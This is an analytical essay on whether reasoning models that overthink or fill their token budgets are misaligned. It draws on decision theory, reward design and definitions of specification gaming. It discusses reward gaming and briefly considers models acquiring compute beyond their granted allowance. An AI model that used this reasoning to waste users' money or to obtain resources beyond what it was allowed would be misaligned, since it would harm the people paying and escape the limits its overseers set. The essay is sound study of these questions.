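# When reasoning models spend all the compute they are allowed: misalignment or rational use of a free resource

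## What budget-filling is, and the two ways of judging it

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out a long chain of thought before it answers. The tokens, or word-pieces, that make up this thinking are called reasoning tokens. These models do much better on hard mathematics and logic problems than language models that answer straight away. They also tend to keep thinking after the answer is settled, sometimes until they reach a set limit. Researchers disagree about whether this is a sensible use of a free resource or a sign that training rewarded the wrong thing.

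*Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2024) reports the standard example, in which several models were asked "what is the answer of 2 plus 3?" QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model, reached the right answer within its first 39 tokens, then worked the sum out twelve more times. It split the addition into smaller steps, counted objects, subtracted to check, solved a small equation, converted the numbers to binary and to Roman numerals, and considered whether modular arithmetic might change the result. All 13 solutions gave 5, and the full response was 901 tokens long.

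Other models use more reasoning tokens. *OptimalThinkingBench* (Aggarwal, Kim et al., 2025) includes a set of easy questions. A typical one is how long a 1-meter steel rod is in centimeters. Magistral-Small-2506 answered 95.7% of the set correctly and used an average of 3,303 reasoning tokens per question.

### What the training rewards

Developers train reasoning models by reinforcement learning. The model writes several complete attempts at a problem with a known answer, and a program checks each final answer. The training procedure then makes the tokens of the better attempts more likely and the tokens of the worse ones less likely. In *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, Arora and Zanette (2025) write the reward as 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it isn't, so training optimizes the model's average accuracy. This is called an outcome reward, and it doesn't depend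 on the length of the chain of thought.

Suppose the model makes four attempts at a problem. One reaches the right answer after 50 tokens, one reaches it after 2,000, and two are wrong. In the scheme Arora and Zanette use, each attempt's score is its reward minus the average reward of the other three, so both right attempts get 1 − 1/3 = 2/3 and both wrong ones get −2/3. Every token in an attempt gets that attempt's score, including the tokens that came after the answer.

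*Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) also compares 50 tokens with 2,000, and concludes that the missing signal "inadvertently encourages" chains of thousands of tokens.

 That goes a step too fast. Equal scores make the reward indifferent to length, and indifference by itself pushes in neither direction. Something has to tie length to success. One candidate is that rechecking really does catch errors. Wei, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Rollout Editing for Reducing Overthinking in RL-Trained Reasoning Models*, propose another. If successful attempts happen to contain slightly more rechecking than failed ones early in training, the rechecking shares the credit with the reasoning that found the answer, and further training amplifies it. (They add that this needn't reinforce every token after the answer. It depends on the correlation.)

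Compute is a free resource for a model when using more of it doesn't lower any part of the reward. To penalize length, Arora and Zanette multiply the reward of 1 for a correct answer by (1 − α·f(length)), where f rises from 0 to 1 as the answer gets longer relative to other correct answers to the same problem, and α sets the strength of the penalty. If α is 0, the reward depends only on correctness. A positive α lowers the reward for longer correct answers, but they still score higher than wrong ones.

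### Budgets, realized use and the bill

A budget is the most that a system may use on a task, in tokens, money, tool calls or time. Its realized use is the amount it consumes. On older Claude models, the customer sets a budget of thinking tokens, and the model may leave part of it unspent, especially above 32,000, according to Anthropic's *extended thinking*. A later page, Anthropic's *Extended thinking*, names the field in each response that reports realized use. Budget and realized use can differ so much that *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026), a study of bias at different budgets, analyses its data by the tokens each model produced instead of the label on the setting.

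Newer systems often have no such number. Anthropic's *Steering thinking* describes models that decide whether and how much to think, with an effort level that the customer can optionally set. OpenAI offers effort levels that range from "none" to "max", depending on the model, and says that its models use fewer tokens on simpler tasks. A model can't use up an effort level, so the relevant measure for these systems is how many tokens the model actually uses.

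Budget-filling means using all or nearly all of a budget, whether or not the task needs it. Overthinking means continuing to reason after the answer could have been given, and it can happen far below the ceiling. The 901 tokens on 2 plus 3 would take up less than 3% of a 32,000-token budget. The Decoder's *Study shows why reasoning models often think far beyond the solution* describes a milder case from researchers at ByteDance, in which a model reached the right answer after 500 tokens and then used another 452 to confirm it. A model can also use its whole budget without overthinking, if it is working on a proof that needs every token. Evidence of overthinking is therefore not enough to show that a model will fill whatever budget it gets.

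Someone pays for the reasoning tokens either way. Providers bill them as output, even though the customer can't see them, according to OpenAI's *Reasoning models*. In an example from a post on OpenAI's developer forum, *How are reasoning tokens, cached tokens, input tokens, and output tokens counted*, 3,000 reasoning tokens and a 300-token answer are billed as about 3,300 output tokens. Customers may also pay for thinking they didn't request. AWS's *Adaptive thinking* warns that an application that moves from Claude Sonnet 4.6 to Sonnet 5 starts incurring charges for thinking tokens with no change in its requests, because Sonnet 5 thinks by default and Sonnet 4.6 did not.

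Users also have to wait. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (Zhai, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports delays of tens of seconds before the first word of an answer. Arora and Zanette point out that even a large provider may run at a loss if it has to match a competitor's model while paying for long chains of thought, and they list carbon emissions as another drawback. A reward that equals 1 for a correct answer doesn't account for any of these drawbacks.

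### Two verdicts on the same behaviour

One position, the free-resource view, holds that the model does what maximizes its reward and is not at fault for doing so. *OS-Pruner* (2026) shortens chains of thought using a sensible stopping rule, which is to continue only while the expected improvement in the answer outweighs the penalty for using more tokens. If there is no penalty, any chance of improvement justifies another step. Twelve more derivations of 2 plus 3 look silly, but the reward didn't penalize them, and they might have caught a mistake if there had been one.

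Zhai and colleagues make the most general version of this argument. They prove that, in a simplified model of reasoning, when the reward ignores length, no policy with a finite expected stopping time is optimal. They conclude that overthinking is a "structural consequence" of such rewards rather than a bug in particular models.

A defender can add that "settled" is an outside observer's judgement. Wei and colleagues locate the point at which the answer emerges by using a verifier with access to the correct answer, which the model doesn't have. A student with twenty minutes left in an exam, and no credit for leaving early, does well to check her work. The strength of this defence depends on how much doubt there is to remove, and there can't be much about 2 plus 3.

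A specification gap is a difference between what the reward measures and what the system's users want. Users want correct answers soon and at a reasonable price, but the reward counts only correctness, so on this view a high score doesn't justify filling the budget. Chen and colleagues take this view when they say that reasoning involves matching complexity to the problem as well as being accurate. Aggarwal and colleagues describe the result for users as higher cost and less utility.

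Developers may choose not to penalize length. Wei and colleagues warn that a simple length penalty can suppress useful thinking, and a developer who cares most about very hard problems might accept some waste on easy ones. That trade-off seems real, but the gap remains for a customer with an easy question, who still pays for tokens she would have declined.

Both views can be true, because the free-resource view is about whether the model does what its reward favors, and the specification-gap view is about whether that reward matches what people want. Zhai and colleagues in effect hold both, since they call endless thinking optimal under an outcome-only reward but say that no training pipeline should use such a reward. Some of the apparent disagreement comes from the word "misalignment". *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, uses it for a mismatch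 between the effort a model spends and the difficulty of the problem. Such a mismatch does not imply that the model has aims of its own.

Either view can fail. The rational-use view fails if further thinking makes the model get fewer answers right, because the habit then lowers its own reward and is an ordinary mistake. The misalignment view fails if customers would gladly pay for all the extra checking, because the model is then doing what they want.

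### What each view predicts

If tokens are free and each one might help, a model should use more of them as its budget grows, and it should reach the limit on problems where real doubt remains. Taken literally, the theorem of Zhai and colleagues describes a model that never stops on its own while the problem is unsolved. A model that regularly gives up on hard problems far below its limit is not following that policy. Once the answer is certain, though, stopping and continuing earn the same reward, so the free-resource view doesn't predict either one. The specification-gap view requires only that people pay for more thinking than they would choose, which can happen at 900 tokens, whether or not the model reaches its limit.

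The free-resource view depends more than the specification-gap view on whether the extra tokens raise accuracy. Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026), in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, frame the test as a comparison, at a single point in the reasoning chain, between the probability that the answer the model would give now is correct and the probability that its eventual answer will be. If the current answer is more likely to be correct, continuing lowers the expected reward, so it can't be defended as reward-maximizing. The specification-gap view is compatible with small gains in accuracy, because it holds that those gains are worth less to the user than the tokens and the wait.

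Experimenters can make compute scarce in two ways that are easy to confuse. They can give the model one token allowance for ten questions, so tokens wasted on the first question are unavailable for the last. A model that cared only about accuracy would ration them. Or they can tell the model that each token costs a cent while still scoring only its answers. A model that cared only about accuracy would then have no reason to change its behavior, but a model that served its user's wishes would. Ignoring a stated price is therefore compatible with both views. Failing to ration a shared allowance counts against the free-resource view, because the model gets fewer answers right by using too many tokens early. That behavior might be closer to a reflex than to a rational choice.

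Both views predict that penalizing length during training will shorten the chains, so success there can't decide between them, though it can test them against other explanations. The ByteDance researchers, for example, attribute much of the problem to common methods of sampling a model's output, which they say keep the model from stopping when it is ready to. Training with a length penalty also shows whether the removed tokens were useful, because accuracy will fall if some of them were and hold if none were.

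A reward can fail to penalize the use of resources other than tokens. An agent also runs searches and programs, and it may spend money. Docker lets customers of its agent software set a combined cap on thinking, tool calls and output for a whole task. By the free-resource argument, an agent should use as much of any unpenalized resource as might help, up to the limit. On the specification-gap view, budget-filling would spread to other resources only where the reward fails to penalize their use too, so an agent trained with a penalty on tool calls but not on tokens might make few tool calls and still use many tokens.

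Resource acquisition means obtaining compute, money or access beyond what was granted, which goes further than budget-filling. Rechecking a sum within an allowance is not evidence that a model tends to enlarge the allowance. But the argument that excuses the rechecking also applies beyond the limit. If more compute would raise the chance of a correct answer, and the reward includes no penalty for obtaining it, then obtaining it also maximizes the reward. Anyone who defends budget-filling only because it maximizes the reward has to explain where that defence stops applying.

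## Theory: when using all available compute maximizes the reward

The argument that a free resource is worth using is much older than reasoning models. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good published a short proof that a rational decision maker never expects to do worse by looking at free evidence before choosing. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, points to two forerunners, an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by Janina Hosiasson. If the proof's assumptions also hold for thinking, Good's result gives the free-resource view a mathematical basis.

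### Good's theorem

Suppose a model has to answer A or B and earns a reward of 1 for the right answer. It gives A a probability of 60%, so answering A straight away earns 0.6 on average. It could first run a free check that points to the right answer 80% of the time. If it then gives the answer the check points to, it earns 0.8 on average.

Now suppose the model starts out 90% sure of A. A check that points to B would lower that to 69%, and the model would still answer A. The check can't change the answer, so running it neither raises nor lowers the expected reward.

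Good's proof generalizes this comparison. A reasoner that decides now has to pick one act and keep it, whatever it might have found out. A reasoner that looks first can pick the best act for each finding. In symbols:

max over acts of [ Σ P(e) · EU(act | e) ] ≤ Σ P(e) · [ max over acts of EU(act | e) ]

Here e ranges over the possible findings, P(e) is the probability of each, and EU(act | e) is the expected utility of an act given that finding. The left side is the value of deciding now, and the right side is the value of looking first. The inequality holds because the maximum of an average is never greater than the average of the maxima, as Schwarz puts it in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*. Skyrms writes in *The Value of Knowledge* that the gain is zero only if every finding would lead to the same act or the reasoner already knows what it will find.

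The proof assumes that looking is free. As Ahmed and Salow stress in *Don't Look Now*, this rules out every cost, including time and lost opportunities. The proof also assumes that looking can change the reasoner's beliefs but not the facts that decide whether an act succeeds. The reasoner must update its beliefs by Bayes's rule and then choose the act with the highest expected utility. Skyrms adds that it must be certain in advance that it will do both.

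Mathematics problems meet the condition about facts, since thinking about a problem doesn't change its answer. Schwarz gives an example that fails this condition, in which someone choosing between a crime novel and a biography can read a plot summary of the novel for free, but doing so would spoil it. An outcome reward also makes tokens free up to the limit, except that tokens used on one approach to a problem are not available for another. It is much harder to assume that a language model meets the condition about the reasoner.

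Thinking, however, produces no new evidence, and the ideal reasoner of standard probability theory can't learn from it because it already knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. Skyrms extends the theorem to someone who is "just going to think about some subject matter", provided she trusts her future beliefs. This means that, on the supposition that she will end up 70% confident of a claim, her present probability for it is 70%. A reasoner that meets this condition never expects to lose by thinking more when thinking is free, but one that tends to replace right answers with wrong ones as it thinks doesn't meet it.

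### The value of computation

Good's theorem covers only free evidence, but in 1968 Good also proposed a way to handle costs. Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012), in *Selecting Computations*, credit him with the suggestion that a chess program should choose its computations by how much each one is likely to improve its move. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed the idea into a general theory between 1988 and 1991. Its central quantity is the value of computation, which De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, write as:

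VOC(c, b) = E[ max over a′ of E[U(a′) | b′] − max over a of E[U(a) | b] ] − cost(c)

In this formula, b is the reasoner's current belief, c is a possible computation, b′ is the belief that results from c, and U is the utility of an act. The part in brackets is the improvement in the best available act. The reasoner performs the computation with the highest value, and stops and acts when no computation has a positive value. De Sabbata and colleagues apply this to language models by treating each reasoning token as a computation with a fixed cost.

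In the example above, the check is worth 0.2, minus the penalty for using it, to the model that is 60% sure. A single check is worth nothing to the model that is 90% sure, but the option of a second one makes checking worthwhile. If two independent checks both pointed to B, the model would be only 36% sure of A and should switch. This option raises its expected accuracy from 90% to 92.8%. The model needs the second check only when the first one points to B, so if each check reduces the reward by 0.01, the plan reduces it by 0.0126 on average, which is less than the 0.028 gained from better accuracy.

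A rule that looks only one step ahead can stop too early. *Learning to select computations* (Callaway, Gul and colleagues, 2017) therefore defines the value of a computation to include the benefits and costs of continuing optimally afterwards. Similarly, a step in a reasoning chain that could not have changed the answer by itself may be the first half of a test that could.

Hay and colleagues prove that the expected number of computations under the best policy is at most the value of perfect information divided by the penalty for one computation. When a right answer is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, the value of perfect information is the probability that the model's current answer is wrong. If a model is 60% sure and the penalty is 0.01, it should run at most 40 computations on average. If it is 99.9% sure, the bound is 0.1, so it shouldn't start. As the penalty approaches zero, the bound goes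 to infinity unless the model is completely certain.

The bound applies to the average, and single runs can be much longer. In one of Hay and colleagues' examples, an agent compares an option that succeeds half the time with another that succeeds either a third or two thirds of the time. It can simulate the second option to learn which. One success and one failure cancel out and return the agent to its starting belief, where another simulation is worth as much as it was at the start. There is therefore no limit on how long a run can last, even though every simulation reduces the agent's reward, so one very long chain of thought isn't enough to show that a model has a bad stopping rule.

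When the cost is exactly zero, the value of computation can't be negative for a reasoner that meets Good's conditions. It is positive if the computation, or something it leads to, might improve the answer. Otherwise it is zero, and continuing is as good as stopping. Hay and colleagues break such ties in favour of stopping, but this is a mathematical convention that an outcome reward does not include.

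### Zhai and colleagues' theorem

Zhai and colleagues apply this kind of reasoning to a simplified language model. A problem needs K successful steps. At each point a policy, meaning the rule that selects the model's next move, chooses among three moves on the basis of the trajectory so far:

- ADVANCE attempts a useful step, which succeeds with probability p, independently of the other attempts.
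- IDLE produces text that makes no progress, such as verification or reformulation.
- STOP ends the chain and gives the answer.

The reward R is 1 if at least K attempts succeed before the model stops, and 0 otherwise. T is the number of moves up to and including STOP. Training maximizes E[R] − λE[T], where λ is the penalty per move. An outcome reward corresponds to λ = 0. In that case, every optimal policy has an infinite expected T (Theorem 1), which formalizes the paper's claim about endless thinking.

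The proof constructs a better policy from any policy with a finite expected stopping time. The new policy copies the old one, except that when the old one would stop with fewer than K successes, the new one keeps advancing until it has K. With no limit on the number of independent attempts, the new policy reaches K successes with probability 1.

It remains to show that the old policy sometimes fails. Zhai and colleagues claim that, given the number of attempts M that it makes, the number of successes has a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in M tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability p. All M attempts then fail with probability (1 − p)^M. This is greater than zero, so the old policy is not optimal.

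The binomial claim is false for a policy that can see its own successes. Consider the policy that advances until its K-th success and then stops. If K = 1 and it stopped after four attempts, the first three failed and the fourth succeeded, so the probability that all four failed is 0, whereas the binomial formula gives (1 − p)^4. This policy succeeds with probability 1 after an average of K/p attempts, which is six if K = 3 and p = 0.5. No policy can do better, so this one is optimal, and its expected stopping time is finite, which makes Theorem 1 false if policies can see their successes.

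The improved policy in the proof depends on whether it has K successes yet, so "the trajectory so far" must include the outcomes of attempts and not only the moves. When the proof's construction is applied to a policy that stops on its first move, the improved version advances until it has K successes. If it then stops, it is the counterexample just described.

Hiding the outcomes from every policy would repair most of the argument. The number of attempts then can't depend on which ones succeeded, so the binomial claim holds. Any policy that stops has some chance of stopping too early, which one more attempt would reduce. Only a policy that never stops has a success probability of 1, but it never gives an answer, even though the formula for R counts it as a success. Limiting the number of moves fixes this problem, and the best policy is then to use every available move on attempts.

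### A worked example with hidden progress

Suppose a problem needs one success, each attempt succeeds with probability p = 0.5, and the model can't tell whether an attempt worked. After t attempts, the probability that at least one has succeeded is 1 − 0.5^t. Each attempt adds half as much to this probability as the one before.

| Attempt | Chance of success so far | Gain from this attempt | Gain minus a price of 0.01 |
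| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.5000 | 0.5000 | 0.4900 |
| 2 | 0.7500 | 0.2500 | 0.2400 |
| 3 | 0.8750 | 0.1250 | 0.1150 |
| 4 | 0.9375 | 0.0625 | 0.0525 |
| 5 | 0.9688 | 0.0313 | 0.0213 |
| 6 | 0.9844 | 0.0156 | 0.0056 |
| 7 | 0.9922 | 0.0078 | −0.0022 |

If each attempt reduces the reward by 0.01, the sixth is the last one worth making, so the model stops there with a 98.4% chance of being right. If there is no penalty and the limit is 20 attempts, the model maximizes its reward by making all 20, which is budget-filling. The last 14 attempts raise its chance of being right from 98.4% to about 99.9999%, and the twentieth alone adds roughly one in a million.

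Even a very small penalty per attempt has a large effect. With a penalty of 0.0001, a hundredth of the one in the table, the model stops after 13 attempts.

If the model can see whether each attempt worked, it can stop at its first success, which takes two attempts on average. With the same limit of 20, it is just as likely to be right as the model that always makes 20 attempts, and it uses about a tenth of the compute. So even when attempts are free, the model needs to use its whole budget only if it can't tell when it has succeeded.

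A compute penalty also has a different effect here. It gives the model a reason to stop promptly once it has solved the problem, but not to give up before then. While the problem is unsolved, the next attempt has a 50% chance of solving it, which adds far more to the expected reward than the 0.01 penalty takes away, so the model should continue however many attempts have failed.

### When doubt remains

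Real reasoning models fall between these two cases because they can check their work, but the checks are fallible. Suppose a model starts with even odds that an answer is right and runs independent checks that are each right 80% of the time. Each check that agrees with the answer multiplies the odds in its favour by four. Four agreeing checks give odds of 256 to 1, or a probability of 99.6%. QwQ-32B-Preview produced twelve extra derivations for 2 plus 3, and twelve agreeing checks would give odds of about 17 million to 1.

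The model's doubt never reaches zero, so if checks are free and unlimited, it always has some reason to run more. If each check reduced the reward by 0.01, the bound from Hay and colleagues would rule out further checks once the model was more than 99% sure, so the four agreeing checks would be enough. If checks don't reduce the reward, one can defend running all twelve on the free-resource view.

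The calculation overstates the value of extra checks in two ways. It starts from even odds, when any capable model should be nearly certain about 2 plus 3. It also assumes the checks are independent, although the same model produces all of them and may repeat the same mistake. If a second derivation would contain any error that was in the first, their agreement is little evidence that the answer is right, so more checks of that kind have little or no value, even when they are free.

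Zhai and colleagues' model omits this benefit of checking because they class verification as IDLE, which by definition contributes nothing. Under a limit, every IDLE move before the K-th success replaces an attempt, so a model with hidden progress should never idle. The corrected theorem therefore explains why a model would keep making new attempts, but not why it would restate and recheck, which makes up much of the redundancy they describe in real chains. Explaining rechecking as a sensible use of free compute requires treating it as informative, which the value-of-computation formula can do.

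### When the model knows that it is done

Once a model that can see its progress reaches its K-th success, STOP and IDLE are both optimal, as long as it eventually gives its answer. Overthinking is therefore only one of many optimal behaviours in this situation, although Zhai and colleagues write that a length-agnostic reward makes it "the unique optimal behaviour".

A limit can create the same kind of tie before the model is certain. Callaway and colleagues study an agent that has to predict one of two outcomes, such as whether a stock will rise or fall. Each computation gives it one noisy piece of evidence for one of the outcomes, and it can run at most 29. If the agent treats the outcomes alike at the start, it should predict whichever one has more pieces of evidence. Once one outcome has 15 pieces, the other can't catch up within the limit. The prediction could still be wrong, but the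 remaining computations can't change it. Even when computation is free, the agent can stop after 15 computations if all the evidence agrees, leaving almost half its budget unused.

Any penalty on compute, however small, breaks these ties in favour of stopping. Without a penalty, the extra length must have another source, such as the accidental correlation between rechecking and success that Wei and colleagues describe. It could also come from imitation, where a developer trains a student model on chains of thought that a teacher model wrote. Zhai and colleagues argue that the student inherits an unbounded expected stopping time from its teacher. This doesn't follow, because the chains in the training data are finite and a student that copies them well also copies where they end. The student may well inherit the teacher's redundancy, but the examples would explain that without the theorem.

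The theorem is also about the best possible policy, which training may not find. Zhai and colleagues emphasize that their result holds for any reinforcement learning algorithm, but that is because the algorithm plays no part in it. The result describes which policy scores highest on the objective, and it can't be used to tell how close a particular model has come to that policy.

### When thinking can lose a correct answer

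Free thinking can't hurt Good's ideal reasoner, because it changes its answer only when it has reason to, but a language model might replace a right answer with a wrong one. Suppose another pass over a problem corrects a wrong answer 30% of the time and makes a right answer wrong 5% of the time. If the current answer is right with probability q, the pass changes the expected reward by 0.3(1 − q) − 0.05q.

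At q = 0.6, the pass adds 0.09. At q = 0.95, it subtracts about 0.03, so the model should stop even though the reward doesn't penalize the extra compute. The pass breaks even at q = 0.3/0.35, or about 86%. A model that keeps making such passes will drift towards 86% accuracy wherever it starts, even at 95%.

The rates in this example are invented, and real rates vary by problem. On 2 plus 3, the chance of spoiling the answer may be close to zero. But whenever both rates are above zero, there is some level of confidence beyond which another pass does more harm than good. The risk is therefore greatest when the first answer is already very reliable, which is also when extra thinking is most likely to look wasteful but harmless.

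Philosophers have found similar exceptions to Good's theorem. In *Rational Aversion to Information*, Neth shows that an agent who isn't certain of updating correctly can be rationally required to refuse free and relevant information. Skyrms gives the example of a prisoner who would do better not to look, because he expects his captor to put a worm in his brain that will make him update on the opposite of whatever he observes.

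Ahmed and Salow argue that looking can hurt even someone who updates correctly. They describe a clock with 60 unmarked positions and a single hand. A quick look reveals the hand's position only to within one place on either side, so if it points to 53, the observer learns that it is at 52, 53 or 54. Two of those three numbers are even, so she becomes 67% confident that the number is even when it is odd. If the number is even, she becomes 67% confident that it is odd. If she can pay 60 cents for a bet on odd or even that returns a dollar if it wins, looking leads her to buy the losing bet every time. Without looking, she would give each bet a 50% chance of winning and buy neither.

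The example depends on the observer not knowing exactly what her evidence is, since otherwise she could work out the position of the hand. Some philosophers deny that such ignorance is possible, and Ahmed and Salow say only that the matter is far from obvious. If it is possible, careful updating isn't enough to make free thinking safe. The same problem could arise for a model that can't determine exactly what its own checks have established.

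The value-of-computation formula does not protect against this kind of mistake, because it measures improvement by the reasoner's own later beliefs. If a model becomes more confident without becoming more accurate, the formula counts the extra confidence as a gain. Callaway and colleagues note that their version matches the true expected reward if the agent's model is unbiased. An outcome reward doesn't have this weakness, since it depends on whether the answer is correct. Attempts that lose a right answer score lower, so training on this reward should discourage harmful thinking even though it doesn't penalize token use.

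It is hard to tell from a chain's length whether this kind of harm has occurred. In Zhai and colleagues' data, DeepSeek-R1 is least accurate in its longest chains, but they interpret unusual length as a sign that the model is struggling. A model might do badly on the problems that lead to such long chains however long it thought.

When the reward does not penalize compute, a model can thus think redundantly and still maximize the reward, but it does not always need to. The argument that using all the compute is rational is strongest when the model is uncertain and its next step might resolve the uncertainty, because using the whole budget can then be the only way to maximize the reward.

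## Theory: costs the reward leaves out, and what counts as misalignment

An outcome reward doesn't penalize a model for using tokens, but somebody still pays for them. The specification-gap view starts from this mismatch and draws on a theorem about objectives that omit something people care about, and on the economics of contracts with missing terms.

### When an objective leaves something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who cares about several attributes of the world and a robot whose objective includes only some of them. The person always prefers more of each attribute. Resources are limited, so beyond some point the robot can increase one attribute only by reducing another.

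For a reasoning model, let the attributes be accuracy and the money left in the budget. (Time saved would work the same way.) The outcome reward depends only on accuracy. If the model settles on a policy that leaves some money unspent, and spending a little more would raise accuracy slightly, then the policy wasn't optimal. The same argument applies until there is nothing left to spend. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use this argument to prove their first theorem, that if the optimization converges, every attribute missing from the objective ends up at its lowest possible value. Under a token limit, the money left is lowest when the model has used every token it is allowed, which is budget-filling.

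The proof needs the trade-off to hold everywhere. It defines the feasible states as those with C(s) ≤ 0, where C increases strictly with every attribute, so giving up a little of one attribute always makes room for a little more of another. Tokens meet this condition only while more thinking can still improve accuracy. Like the free-resource argument, the theorem therefore explains budget-filling on hard problems but not the redundant checking of settled answers. It also assumes that the robot reaches the best state for its objective, and a trained model may fall well short of that.

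Spending the whole budget isn't necessarily bad for the person. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note that the outcome "may not even be suboptimal", since someone who values accuracy highly enough would make the same choice. Their second theorem gives two conditions that together mean optimizing the incomplete objective pushes the person's utility below any given level. The first is that moving far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. The second is that at least one omitted attribute can fall low enough to outweigh the gains elsewhere.

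A reasoning model with no token limit would meet both conditions if more thinking always helped a little. Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so a question worth $1 can't bring in more than $1, while the bill can grow indefinitely. A token limit removes the second condition by capping the bill. At $10 per million tokens, a model limited to 32,000 tokens can waste at most 32 cents on a question, though that could still add up to $320,000 over a million questions.

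Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model may also explain why an incomplete objective can work well at first. In their example, the designers of a recommendation system care about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but reward only the first two. Total utility rises for a while, levels off and then falls, because further gains in the rewarded attributes reduce the others too much. Attributes in the model can be ranked by how much the person cares about them in the current state, relative to the resources they use. Rewarding the highest-ranked attributes makes the person better off, at least for small changes and for a robot that doesn't waste resources. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore want people to keep updating the objective as the world changes.

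Rewarding accuracy alone is reasonable when a model gets 40% of its problems right, because accuracy probably matters most at that stage. Once the model reaches 98%, each further point may take many more tokens, and their cost may matter more than the added accuracy. On this account, the developer's mistake would be to keep the old reward after the model had improved.

### Incomplete contracts and externalities

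Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compare a reward function to a contract between a principal, who wants something done, and an agent, who does it. A complete contract would fix the agent's payment for every action in every situation. Real contracts rarely come close. An agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas for $200 may not cover a hurricane that destroys the crop, or peas that arrive rotten. The authors call misspecified rewards "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable" because designers can't think of everything, some terms take too much effort to work out, and nobody knows how to put others into a reward.

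None of these reasons fits tokens very well. A program can count them exactly, and Arora and Zanette's penalty is one short formula. Measuring whether a particular stretch of thinking was useful is much harder. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield discuss a similar problem with paying teachers. A school that pays them by test scores may get more test preparation and less teaching of creative problem-solving, so a fixed salary may work better even though scores are easy to measure. A developer might likewise leave length out of the reward to avoid the loss of useful thinking that Wei and colleagues warn about.

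The economic theory also includes a remedy, selling the firm to the agent. An agent who collects all of a project's returns and bears all its costs has an incentive to make the choices the owner would want. For a reasoning model, the equivalent is a reward of the answer's value minus the full cost of producing it.

The omitted cost resembles what economists call an externality, a cost that falls on someone other than the person who decides. A factory owner who pays for coal but not for the damage from its smoke will burn too much coal, and a tax equal to the damage corrects this. A length penalty works like a tax on tokens. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cite the general result behind the factory example, the first welfare theorem. It guarantees that voluntary trade is efficient only if markets are perfectly competitive and people can trade in everything, including effects on third parties.

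The analogy is imperfect because the user isn't a bystander. She buys the tokens at a published price and can switch to another provider. The reward leaves out her token bill, but the sale includes it, whereas carbon emissions can be left out of both. Competition might therefore push developers to include the missing cost in training. However, Artola Velasco, Rontogiannis and colleagues (2026) argue in *Test-Time Compute Games* that charging for compute gives providers a reason to use more of it even when the answers hardly improve.

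### The same tokens for two users

To set the right tax on tokens, a developer needs to know what a correct answer is worth. Suppose 10,000 extra tokens raise a model's accuracy from 90% to 92% and cost $0.10, at $10 per million tokens. If a correct answer is worth $1 to the user, the extra accuracy is worth $0.02, and she loses $0.08. If a correct answer is worth $100, the extra accuracy is worth $2, and she gains $1.90. She breaks even at $5 per correct answer.

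The same behaviour is thus wrong for one user and right for another. The dollar price of tokens is public, but the reward leaves out their price relative to the value of the answer, which differs from user to user. If a correct answer earns a reward of 1, the 10,000 tokens should reduce the reward by 0.10 for the user with $1 at stake and by 0.001 for the user with $100 at stake. The extra accuracy raises the expected reward by 0.02. If the same penalty applies to both users, the model should keep thinking for both when the penalty is below 0.02 and stop for both when it is above 0.02. Either way, it serves one of them badly unless it has some information about which user it is serving, perhaps from an effort setting or the prompt.

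Measuring results per dollar doesn't solve this problem. *From Token-Max to Outcome-Max* (2026) defines an objective that divides the expected number of verified successes by the expected cost of compute. Suppose the model reaches 90% accuracy at $0.10 per question without the extra tokens. It then produces 9 correct answers per dollar, compared with 4.6 if it uses them, so the ratio is higher for both users if the model stops. The formula leaves out the value of a correct answer, so the user with $100 at stake would give up $1.90 per question by following it.

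Some tokens, however, are wasted no matter how much the answer is worth. In *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?* (2026), raising an agent's effort setting from Low to High used 0.99 million more tokens and increased its success rate from 69.7% to 78.4%. Whether that is worth paying for depends on the value of a completed task. Moving from High to Max used another 0.80 million tokens with no measurable improvement, and 81% of the additional tokens went to tasks whose outcome didn't change. On average, the customer gains nothing from that step. A developer can therefore reduce this waste without knowing anything about individual users, since even a small penalty on tokens discourages using them where they add nothing.

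### Applying the definitions of misalignment

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield consider an AI misaligned whenever it chooses its behaviour by a reward function that differs from "the true welfare of relevant humans". By that standard, a model that follows an accuracy-only reward is misaligned with anyone who pays for its tokens. Almost every other trained system is misaligned too, since Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield regard some misspecification of the reward as unavoidable. Under narrower definitions, whether the model is misaligned also depends on facts about the developer, the training or the model itself.

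#### Specification gaming

*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines the term as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. In one example, designers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face, but the robot flipped the red block over instead.

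A reasoning model that gives the right answer after 900 tokens has done much more of what its developer wanted than the robot that flipped the block. Whether it has achieved the intended outcome depends on whether the developer wanted just a correct answer or a correct answer within a reasonable number of tokens. The robot was also rewarded for flipping the block, whereas QwQ-32B-Preview gained nothing from its twelve extra derivations of 2 plus 3, so redundant checking exploits no loophole.

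Budget-filling fits the definition better when the extra tokens raise accuracy. For the user with $1 at stake, they increase the reward but leave her 8 cents worse off. Krakovna and colleagues place surprising solutions on a spectrum from undesirable, such as the flipped block, to desirable, such as a move by the Go program AlphaGo that human experts hadn't expected. They say there is no objective way to tell the two kinds apart. Spending extra reasoning tokens can fall at either end of the spectrum, depending on who is paying for them.

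In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a stand-in reward unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward. The outcome reward fails this test for the user with $1 at stake, and also for the user with $100 at stake once the gains become small enough. To the user with $100 at stake, an attempt that raises the chance of success by one in a million is worth a hundredth of a cent, enough to buy only 10 tokens at $10 per million.

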